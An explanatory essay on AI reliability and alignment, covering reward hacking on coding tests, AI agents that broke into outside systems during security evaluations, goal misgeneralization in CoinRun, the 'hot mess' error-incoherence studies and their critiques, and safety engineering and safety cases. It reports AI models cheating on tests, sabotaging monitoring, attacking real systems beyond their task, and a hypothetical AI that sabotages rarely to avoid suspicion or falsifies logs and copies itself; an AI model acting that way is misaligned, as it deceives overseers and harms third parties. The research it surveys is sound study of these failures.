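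A year later, METR tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, could complete half the time. It defined a task's length as the time a skilled person needs for it. METR (2026) found that Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Because of the cheating, METR did not consider any of these estimates reliable. Buntz (2026) noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledged some cheating in its own report on the model.

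*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, describes similar problems reported by other developers. The software company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts at coding problems by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and it judged that 63% of the successful attempts had found an existing solution instead of working one out. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, but the reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it mentioned these creatures more often, OpenAI used some of their answers to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins.

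Rogero's survey for MIRI, which has warned about this kind of failure for years, found that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on how often they cheat is mixed. In two of the studies he cites, more capable models generally cheated more, though each study found one company's models to be an exception. A third study found that more capable models cheated less.

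Flaws in a scoring program can also affect how a model behaves outside the tests. Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to reward hack during training also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. A programmer's mistake in an automatic test could therefore help produce a misaligned model. According to Rogero, Anthropic reduced this effect by telling models during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, so that doing it did not teach them to disobey, but this remedy is incomplete.

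Training that punishes a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating still rewards any cheating the monitor misses, and OpenAI has found that models trained this way sometimes just cheat more subtly. METR recommended using the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring program and then fixing it, as Sims had fixed his simulator.

In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents taking security tests had broken into outside organizations' systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the company had told the models they were offline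 and the models had kept to their assigned task. After finding a fourth case, Anthropic came to think the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, though it still believed that properly isolated test environments would have prevented the incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests, according to Rogero's review of the published investigations. At Anthropic, the faulty set-up allowed the models to reach real systems, but they attacked those systems because they were pursuing their task.

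### Which reliability assumptions fail

Calculations of how long to test a program assume that inputs will have the same distribution in testing as in use. An optimizer undermines this assumption because its search determines which states the program enters, and a better search will enter different ones. A billion hours without failure under a weak optimizer may therefore be little evidence that the program will get through its first hour under a strong one.

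Even a test with realistic inputs can mislead if the system's survival depends on the result. In one of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to prevent digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying. When he made the inputs match normal conditions, they evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. The organisms needed no understanding to evolve this way, because the test removed those that behaved differently. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast whole lines of descent copied themselves.

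Independent checks also give less protection against an optimizer. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, but an optimizer can defeat checks even when they are independent. Suppose three programs each check a different part of an answer, and each wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 bad versions of its part. A random bad answer will pass all three about once in a billion tries. But if the optimizer learns which checks each answer passed, it can work on one part at a time. Each part will take about 1,000 tries, so the optimizer can get a bad answer through in about 3,000.

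One failure can also affect everything scored by the same program. In another of the stories, a system evolved repairs for faulty programs, scoring each candidate by comparing its output with files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate perfect marks, although they were still broken.

Much of the reliability critics' case still applies. Small changes can have enormous effects, and passing a test proves little about states nobody tested. Isolating a system and giving people a way to stop it can limit the damage from either a bug or a wrong goal, provided the system cannot defeat these measures.

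Mathematical proof becomes more useful in one respect, because it covers every state, no matter how the program reaches it. If engineers could prove that a scoring program never gives a high score to an answer that breaks its specification, no search could find an exception. The specification could still be wrong, as it was for Smith's factoring program.

Testers usually look for failures, but with an optimizer they also have to investigate surprisingly good results. Feldt became suspicious because his results were too good, and METR found much of o3's cheating by inspecting unusually high scores. Inspecting high scores will work less well if models learn to cheat in ways that produce believable ones.

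Feldt also concluded from the aircraft case that engineers can use a search to find bugs that people miss, and so test their own software before anybody relies on it. His work helped start a field that does this. Such a search could find the one flawed state in a billion that a million random tests would almost certainly miss. But a more capable optimizer may later find flaws that the search could not.

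## Experiments that separate inconsistent errors from pursuit of a wrong goal

A single unwanted action by a machine seldom shows whether the machine made a mistake or pursued the wrong goal. To tell the two apart, researchers have moved the target a system is meant to pursue and checked whether the system follows it. They have also given systems the same task many times to see whether the failures vary, as inconsistent errors should, or stay much the same, as they should when a system pursues a wrong goal.

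### The program that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The program received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. They then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere the player could reach.

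The program still reached the right-hand end skilfully, but it often missed the coin. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that a program trained this way typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its makers did not intend.

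The reward matched what the researchers wanted, which was for the program to get the coin. But on every training level, reaching the coin also meant reaching the right-hand end, so the reward did not favor one goal over the other. Yudkowsky's example of a network that learned to detect cloudy weather instead of tanks may never have happened, but CoinRun is a documented case of the same mistake. It also shows that misalignment can arise without a bug or a specification error.

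The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the less often the program ran past it. When Shah and colleagues scattered the coins over just the last fifth of each level, the program learned to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a training method that produced a program that pursued the coin. The program practised on the new levels but received no reward information there. All these remedies required somebody to think of moving the coin, and designers can overlook such conditions, as the designers of the Thule radar overlooked the moon.

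It is less clear that the program had a goal at all, since a habit of moving right would produce the same behavior. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It tended to choose the gem. This means it had learned the wrong target only if the researchers had meant "line" rather than "yellow". The researchers designed these tests to bring out the failure, so the results show that it can happen but not how often it does.

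### A theory that smarter systems are messier

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google, doubted that very capable systems would pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly. In what he called the hot mess theory, he argued that pursuing only one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex.

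He tested it with a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, living things, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the 60 by intelligence, and the last six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explained their behaviour and how far they avoided undermining themselves. None of the participants knew the theory. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

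The impressions of eleven people are weak evidence about machines that nobody has built. The question about coherence also combined how unified someone's goals are with how efficiently they pursue them, and someone with many unrelated interests may still pursue each one efficiently. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub thought it more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings. A LessWrong reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argued that incoherent systems would struggle to compete commercially with coherent ones. If so, companies would tend to build and sell coherent systems, whether or not greater intelligence generally makes systems less coherent.

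### Two systems that each fail a fifth of the time

Sohl-Dickstein later moved to Anthropic, where he and others replaced the opinions with measurements. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divided AI models' errors into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging many attempts at the same task, and variance is the scatter of the attempts around their average.

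Suppose a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and a system succeeds at a certain task with probability p. Its average score is p, which falls short of a perfect score by 1 − p. The error then divides as follows:

squared bias + variance = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

Hägele and colleagues defined error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance. They calculated it for a set of tasks by adding up the variance on all the tasks and dividing by the total error.

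Two systems can each fail 20% of the time and have different error-incoherence. A consistent system always fails the same fifth of the tasks and always succeeds at the rest. Its result on each task never varies, so all its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. An erratic system has a 20% chance of failing each task on any attempt. On each task its squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04, and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.16/(0.04 + 0.16), or 0.8.

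A test that reported only average success would give 80% both to a system that fails at random and to one that always fails the same fifth of its tasks, but their owners would have to treat them differently. Someone who can recognize a right answer can run the erratic system again, and three attempts in a row will all fail only eight times in a thousand. Running the consistent system again doesn't help, but its owners can find out which tasks it fails and give those to somebody else.

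### What the measurements found

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which were then leading models. These are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on advanced science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 programming problems from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For the programming problems, they applied the squared measure above to each automatic test of the code. For multiple choice, they mainly used a logarithmic version.

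The clearest result was that errors were more inconsistent on questions the models reasoned about for longer. This held for every leading model and type of task the researchers measured. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. The same was true of programming attempts that took more steps. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models used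 the extra room to correct themselves.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggested that longer attempts may give more scattered answers because of the questions rather than the models. On many questions, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long argument can lead to any of them. Long attempts would then be more scattered no matter who made them. This could well be part of the explanation. Someone relying on the model would still face the scatter, but scatter with this cause would be a poor reason to expect future models to become muddled.

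Model size had a mixed effect on how consistent the errors were. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on all groups of MMLU questions. As the models grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, but their error-incoherence on the hardest questions stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise in error-incoherence on the hardest questions.

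Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimizer that moves in steps of fixed length toward the lowest point of a long, narrow, four-dimensional valley. The models learned from 20,000 recorded paths and then had to produce their own, choosing each step from wherever the last one had left them. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpreted this as models learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably.

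But these models made no random choices during the test, so a model would always take the same path from the same starting point. The variance must therefore have come from differences between starting points. When a smaller model stopped in the wrong place, it had gone off course rather than aimed for that place.

Finally, the researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. Averaging 32 attempts by the erratic system in the example would cut its variance from 0.16 to 0.005, leaving the squared bias of 0.04 as most of the remaining error. Averaging removes only the errors that the attempts do not share, so it would do nothing for the consistent system. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs gave less protection than expected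 for the same reason. Averaging is also impractical when a system acts in the world, because the first attempt may do irreversible damage, such as deleting a database.

### Variance is not a bug, and bias is not a goal

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary for Anthropic's website, they imagined an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Variance and bias correspond only loosely to the worries of the reliability critics and the rationalists, so the conclusion does not put the first group's danger ahead of the second's as clearly as it seems to.

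Many bugs produce the same error every time. The heating controller whose programmer forgot the clock change starts the boiler late every day of the summer, so its error is pure bias. A race condition like the one in the Therac-25 can produce variance, because the result depends on tiny differences in timing. Repeating a task will therefore reveal some bugs as variance and others as bias.

A consistent error also doesn't have to come from a goal. A model can always name Sydney as the capital of Australia without having any goal that involves Sydney. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM observed that a rock would count as extremely coherent, as would a broken model that always gives the same answer.

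A system that pursues a goal very well can also be inconsistent. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, and a commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the measure would treat such play as incoherent. The same problem could arise with sabotage. Suppose an AI has a lasting goal of weakening its owners but acts on it in only one run out of 100, chosen at random to avoid suspicion. By the squared measure, its error-incoherence is 0.99, even though the inconsistency is deliberate.

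Hägele and colleagues divided bias into two parts: the difference between what a model does and what its training rewards, and the difference between what its training rewards and what its makers want. They believed their tasks had hardly any of the second part, because people want correct answers to science questions, and they acknowledged this as a further limit. Where the reward is badly specified, they expected the second part to dominate as greater capability reduces the other errors towards zero. Reward hacking of the kind METR found, where o3 cheated in every run of one task, would appear as bias. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the rationalists' main worry, and Hägele and colleagues concluded that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals had become relatively more important.

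### Disputes over the results

RobertM accepted the finding about longer reasoning but thought the paper overstated the one about size. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. He also objected to using a ratio, because a model with very little variance and even less bias would count as almost completely incoherent even though it almost never made a mistake. Such a model could still be competent enough to be dangerous.

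Hägele and colleagues also argued that almost none of the possible systems of this general kind would act as optimizers, so building one should take considerable effort. RobertM's reply, written by Claude Opus 4.5, was that almost none of the possible systems produce grammatical English either, but training does not choose among them at random. Companies are already putting considerable effort into building systems that can work steadily towards a goal for a long time.

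David Johnston defended the paper in the discussion that followed. He argued that an AI with great general competence and a wrong objective would normally choose the same best action each time, as in CoinRun, so errors that vary between attempts are some evidence against a system being of this kind. He considered this extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems. That seems about right, because the argument works only if the system is not hiding its objective and the tests give it a chance to act on it.

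The paper's authors agreed, in a reply written on their behalf, that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and that the word "coherence" had confused readers. The abstract in the conference listing uses "incoherence", while a later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argued that inconsistent errors have several causes. A model may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to ask for information it needs, or weigh its values wrongly. The post proposed repeating the instruction just before the critical decision. If the model then behaves well, it had probably lost track of the instruction. The test is sensible, but the post reported no results.

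In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more serious problem with the measure. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question many times. Let q be the share of its answers that are correct, and m the share that match its most common answer. In the logarithmic version, error-incoherence is then approximately

(1 − m) / (1 − q)

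If the most common answer is correct, m equals q and the result is 1, however rarely the model is wrong. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore gets the worst possible score, 1. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once gets a better score, 0.125.

This distorts comparisons between weak and strong models. Suppose a weak model always gives the same wrong answer to five of ten questions and slips one time in ten on the others. Summing the numerator and denominator over all ten questions gives 0.5/5.5, or about 0.09. A stronger model always answers the five hard questions correctly and slips only one time in 20 on the rest. It scores 0.25/0.25, or 1, although it makes inconsistent errors half as often. The squared version has a milder form of the same defect. If a system is equally good at every task, its error-incoherence equals its success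 rate, so the erratic system's score would rise from 0.8 to 0.99 if its success rate did.

Graham and colleagues measured the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models again in four other ways, including how often two answers to the same question disagreed and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, so the claim that larger models are less consistent on hard questions now looks doubtful. The result about longer reasoning is probably less vulnerable to this criticism, because models are less accurate on the questions they reason longest about, and lower accuracy would tend to reduce error-incoherence.

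The same researchers also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, on 175 short questions whose answers should not depend on interpretation or taste. One question was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another AI model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 ordinary models averaged only 1.06 positions per question. But the researchers had switched off or limited the models' reasoning and given them no long tasks, so the test does not show whether longer reasoning still makes errors less consistent.

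Models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave were much less consistent. Graham and colleagues asked one model, trained to write insecure code, to describe itself 20 times, and it gave five incompatible identities. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for a misaligned AI, and they usually count how often the model says something bad. That count cannot distinguish a model with a lasting bad goal from one that changes character between answers. Some of these models also became worse at arithmetic, so part of their inconsistency may be general damage from the training.

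### Measuring reliability apart from average success

Kapoor and Narayanan, who had argued that AI should be treated as normal technology, took an engineering approach to the question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took their standards from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They proposed twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

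Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is again the chance of success. It is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if every result is a coin toss. Unlike error-incoherence, it improves when an erratic system makes fewer mistakes:

| System | Average success | Error-incoherence (squared version) | Consistency of outcomes |
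|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same fifth of tasks | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Fails every task one time in five | 80% | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Fails every task one time in 100 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness by making changes that should not matter, such as rewording "cancel my subscription" as "end my plan" or reordering the fields of a database, and calculating how much of its success rate a system kept. They measured predictability by comparing a system's stated confidence with its results, and safety by how often it broke rules and how much harm this did. They left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

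They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved only a little over two years of releases, while accuracy had improved much more. Parnas would not have been surprised that a more capable program could still be hard to trust. But the tests measured ordinary variation and accidental faults, and could not establish failure rates as low as aviation requires, for the reasons Butler and Finelli had given.

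Rabanser and colleagues also excluded deliberate attacks and whether a system has the right values. A system that reliably pursued the wrong goal could therefore do well on most of their measures. The CoinRun program would look very consistent on levels like those it had trained on. The robustness test could expose the wrong goal, but only if the testers included a level with the coin somewhere else, since moving the coin does not change the player's task.

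## What each group cited of the other

Dates partly explain why the two groups did not cite each other. Parnas could not have cited Yudkowsky in 1985 because Yudkowsky was five years old. But the rationalist writers could have cited Parnas, and the critics still publishing after 2005 could have responded to the rationalists.

The six names to look for are Parnas, Smith, Borning, Leveson, Neumann and Perrow. Charles Perrow was an American sociologist whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) influenced many safety engineers. He argued that serious accidents will happen, however careful the operators are, if the parts of a system affect one another in unexpected ways and trouble spreads faster than people can react.

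### Three reference lists

The earliest of the three works is the 2006 draft of Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk. MIRI's Korean translation, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, keeps the 36 references in English. They include books on evolution and psychology, the film *The Matrix*, and a history of the atomic bomb, but nothing by any of the six.

In the draft, Yudkowsky wrote that his search for earlier work had found mostly short, non-technical papers whose only common reference was Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He acknowledged that a widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed the risks of AI. He was looking for work on what he called Friendly AI, so his search would probably have missed papers on missile software.

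The draft still comes close to the critics' subject several times. Yudkowsky mentioned the Y2K problem, the faulty handling of dates that programmers spent the late 1990s repairing, as a case of designers failing to foresee what later systems would need. He also warned that nobody can wait until a safety module is needed, then invent one and add it to a finished AI. The Eastport panel had made a similar complaint in 1985 about contractors who planned to add the missile shield's software at the end. One of Yudkowsky's references, a report on analysing the structure of the brain, came from Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where CPSR had begun eight years before the report appeared.

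*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and five other machine learning researchers published in 2016, has 170 references, including Yudkowsky's chapter and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The paper attributes both to a "futurist community" and describes that community's work as more philosophical than its own, so it belongs only partly to the rationalists' literature. Its references are good evidence of whom machine learning researchers then saw as their predecessors, and the reliability critics were not among them.

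Amodei and his colleagues cited about a dozen works from before 1990, most of them in statistics and economics. The oldest is a 1923 paper on agricultural experiments. Another is a 1969 paper on AI and philosophy co-written by McCarthy, who had accused the SDI critics of speaking beyond their competence. Yudkowsky also cited McCarthy, for the 1955 proposal that gave AI its name.

Amodei and his colleagues also borrowed from software engineering the idea of a contract, a statement of what a component will do and under what conditions. They wrote that most machine learning systems have an "extremely brittle implicit contract", because good performance is assured only if the conditions of use match those of training. The conditions rarely match, and it is difficult to check whether they do. Butler and Finelli's calculations of how long to test a program rest on a similar assumption, but Amodei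 and his colleagues cited machine learning researchers writing in 2014 and 2015 for the idea of contracts.

The third list is in Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They considered the possibility that training could produce a program that was itself an optimizer, with a different goal from the one its makers trained it for. Such a program might behave well until training ended and nobody could correct it. They doubted that engineers could prevent this by making training and use indistinguishable, because a useful system has to solve new problems and could infer that training was over even from a longer running time.

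Hubinger and colleagues did not cite Parnas, though his argument that no test of the shield could resemble the war it was for would have fit well at this point. Their reference list has only 35 entries, and the oldest dated one is from 1997, so the omission shows little about Parnas in particular. They did cite three papers on proving properties of neural networks, but added that such methods could not yet detect dangerous optimization because nobody had a formal specification of what optimization is. Smith had pointed to the same gap in 1985, arguing that a proof is only as good as the description it starts from.

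| Work | References | By the six authors | Closest to the critics' subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's draft (2006) | 36 | 0 | A 1953 theorem on the limits of checking programs |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | 170 | 0 | Proofs about aircraft collision avoidance |
| Hubinger and colleagues (2019) | 35 | 0 | Proofs about neural networks |

The zeros apply only to these 241 entries. The 2008 printing of Yudkowsky's chapter may have a different reference list from the draft. The count does not include Omohundro's paper on AI drives, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, MIRI's 2014 research agenda, or the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Bostrom's book is probably the most likely of these to contain an exception, since its notes are long and cover many fields.

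An influence may also be missing from a reference list. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about Chernobyl and lost space probes, so they plainly thought people could learn something about AI from engineering disasters. But someone can learn about such disasters from a newspaper or a popular history without reading Perrow or Leveson.

### What the critics wrote about AI after 2005

Several of the critics were still writing when *Superintelligence* made the rationalists' argument famous. Parnas published *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* in 2017, in Neumann's column on computer risks in the ACM's magazine. He complained that people used the term AI without defining it. Many programs sold as AI relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but can fail badly in a case nobody considered. He wanted computers to be trustworthy tools and had little interest in making them imitate people.

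Parnas had said much the same in 1985. In one of the eight essays he sent with his resignation, he rejected AI as a basis for the missile shield because the rules that programmers get from studying human experts tend to be incomplete and inconsistent. In both years he objected that such programs are unreliable, and that objection would apply equally to a program that pursued no goal.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith returned to the question he had left open in 1985, whether a machine could have judgment. He distinguished reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgment, which requires caring whether one's picture of the world is right. He thought machine learning had greatly improved reckoning but had not produced judgment. He worried that people would hand computers tasks that need judgment, and that they would come to expect no more than reckoning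 from one another.

Smith's concern is closer to the rationalists' than Parnas's is. Both a reckoning machine in Smith's sense and an optimizer with a proxy objective could act on a poor substitute for what matters without noticing or caring about the difference. But showing that a machine lacks judgment doesn't address the rationalists' fear, which is that a machine could be very good at planning, and so very dangerous, without any of the commitment to the world that Smith considered essential to real intelligence.

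Leveson returned to the critics' original subject in a 2019 essay on how engineers could help prevent an inadvertent nuclear war. As with aircraft and chemical plants, she asked how people, procedures and machines together keep a dangerous process under control. Neumann continued to write about trustworthiness and argued that a system cannot be more trustworthy than its underlying hardware and software. Lucy Suchman, the CPSR founder who had led its discussions on whether automating war was wrong, wrote in 2023 that critics as well as promoters exaggerate AI's power when they treat it as a single, self-evident thing.

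These works are about people who trust machines too much or misunderstand what they are. Their usual remedy is to rely on the machines less or make them more trustworthy. This would also reduce the danger from a misaligned optimizer, but a very capable one might still harm people who never trusted it.

### MIRI's interviews with engineers

The rationalists sought out engineers through MIRI, which in 2013 and 2014 published a long series of interviews with outside experts, several of whom worked on software whose failure could kill people. Greg Morrisett of Harvard talked about secure and reliable systems, Kathleen Fisher about building vehicles that attackers could not take over, and Gerwin Klein and André Platzer about proving programs correct.

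This was direct contact with people who knew how to make software reliable, and their field had advanced since the SDI dispute. The proofs Parnas had seen in 1985 covered programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009, a team led by Klein proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines long, met its specification. But the proof had taken years, and officials had expected the shield to need millions of lines.

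All four specialized in methods of making a program do what its specification says. MIRI hoped such methods might help people trust a very capable AI. In choosing these experts, it drew on the part of software engineering that Smith had thought least able to protect people from a wrong goal. Fisher had recently managed a research programme at DARPA, the agency whose plans for military AI CPSR had opposed. MIRI was consulting the engineers who built reliable military software, who were not necessarily those who had said it could not be built.

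*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by machine learning researchers, cites papers that Platzer co-wrote and praises an "impressive and successful effort" to verify the American aircraft collision avoidance system. It says that this research had paid little attention to modern machine learning, where formal verification is often not feasible. A programmer can state that a collision avoidance system must keep two aircraft a certain distance apart. It is much harder to state what a network that recognizes pedestrians must do, because nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian.

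### Leveson's second audience

Leveson is the one reliability critic whom alignment researchers have read at length, mainly through her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. Rohin Shah, who had criticized the theorem behind Omohundro's drives, summarized the book in his newsletter for alignment researchers in 2020. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had recommended it to him.

Shah illustrated Leveson's point that a reliable machine can still be unsafe with the example of a water tank built from a stronger material. The tank is less likely to burst, but if it does, the water will be at a much higher pressure and do more damage. Leveson instead treats an accident as a failure of control. Every level of a system, from a valve to a government regulator, should keep the level below it within safe limits. This requires an accurate picture of what the lower level is doing, and many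 accidents happen because that picture is wrong.

One case Shah retold was the crash of an airliner whose pilots had permission to fly to a beacon called Rozo, marked R on their paper charts. When one of them entered R in the flight computer, it showed a list of beacons that did not include Rozo. He chose the first, and the aircraft turned and flew into a mountain. The official report blamed the pilots. Leveson thought the design was also at fault because the computer and the charts used different names. A court later found the software's manufacturer 17% liable.

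Shah expected this approach to help governments and companies manage AI, for example by requiring AI systems to report dangerous inventions to a committee before anyone used them. He thought it would help less with alignment. Leveson's method needs a system that engineers can divide into levels with a controller at each, and a neural network is a single trained object. It may have levels inside it, but researchers could not yet describe or control them well enough to use her method.

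His readers disagreed about how much alignment researchers could learn from Leveson. One, who worked in software reliability, thought the researchers should spend more time studying how real systems fail today. Another doubted that safety constraints would hold an AI as capable as people. That objection is serious if the constraint is a rule the AI can evade, but much of Leveson's advice is about the organization that builds the system. For example, a company can reward employees for reporting problems no matter how capable its AI is.

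In 2024 researchers at the British government's AI Safety Institute started from one of Leveson's diagrams to study how people might lose control of AI. A controller in her sense has to observe a process, understand it, decide what to do, and act. An AI could interfere with any of these steps. If it falsified its activity logs, the company running it could no longer observe it properly, and if it copied itself to other computers, the company might be unable to stop it. It might also influence the company's regulator, which an aircraft manufacturer can do but an aircraft can't. This use of Leveson partly answers Shah's doubt, because it divides up the institutions around the AI without dividing up the network itself.

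All of this engages with safety engineering, not with the critics of the 1980s. The two are easy to confuse because Leveson was one of those critics, and her methods grew out of the accidents she studied. But someone can learn those methods without finding out that computer scientists once argued in public about whether to build a missile shield. Shah's account of the book's lessons for AI, for instance, covers controllers and constraints but not military software.

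### Teaching and revising AI safety

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, made safety engineering part of the standard training for newcomers to AI safety. His textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) has a full chapter on it, covering Perrow's theory of normal accidents and Leveson's model of accidents as failures of control. The chapter also counts reliability in nines, so a system that works 99.9% of the time has three, and each extra nine cuts failures to a tenth. Hendrycks has warned prominently about human extinction from AI, and the book presents the rationalists' arguments alongside Perrow's and Leveson's.

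Researchers who were less concerned about extinction also used the critics' field to argue that AI safety had been too narrow. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the problems that Amodei and his colleagues had defined in 2016 with a real case each. The 2016 paper had defined an accident as a case in which a designer had a certain objective in mind but the system produced "harmful and unexpected results". Raji and Dobbe found that the paper's categories described part of what went wrong in practice, and they wanted a fuller account that included the people and institutions around a system.

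The definition depends on what the designer intended, which raises Smith's question about whose intention counts. If a city buys a system to decide who receives a benefit, and it works as both the designer and the city wanted, people who wrongly lose their income have not suffered an accident under this definition. This may be only a matter of wording, since the definition was meant for a particular set of technical problems, but a researcher who looks only for such accidents will overlook some of the ways a system can harm people.

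In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a chapter written in Leveson's honour, Roel Dobbe drew seven lessons for AI from her work and argued that improving the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. One lesson concerns what she calls the curse of flexibility. Because software is so easy to change, designers keep adding functions until nobody understands how they interact. This is close to Parnas's explanation of why software fails, and the idea reached AI researchers through Leveson.

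### Safety cases

AI companies have borrowed the safety case as well as ideas. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators required one for every offshore oil platform after the explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, and the practice is also well established in nuclear power and railways. Its main attraction is that the developer must show that the system is safe, when otherwise a regulator may have to show that it is dangerous.

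In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues set out four arguments a developer could make that an advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. The AI might be unable to cause one, outside controls might prevent it from causing one, or it might be trustworthy even though it could. Failing these, other AI systems that people have good reason to trust might judge it safe. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for more capable models later that year. In 2025 Google DeepMind said it would review a safety case before releasing any model that reached one of its thresholds for dangerous capability.

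These arguments combine the two groups' concerns. To show that controls would work, a company has to consider both bugs in the controls and an AI that searches for them. Showing that the AI is trustworthy is harder, because a system with a wrong goal might behave well throughout its tests. Parnas had asked for good reason to trust a system before anyone relied on it, and a safety case is an attempt to write that reason down, though a good reason may not exist.

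Leveson herself has criticized safety cases, warning in 2011 that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe. An AI developer eager to release a new model would be at least as tempted to assume that the model is safe.

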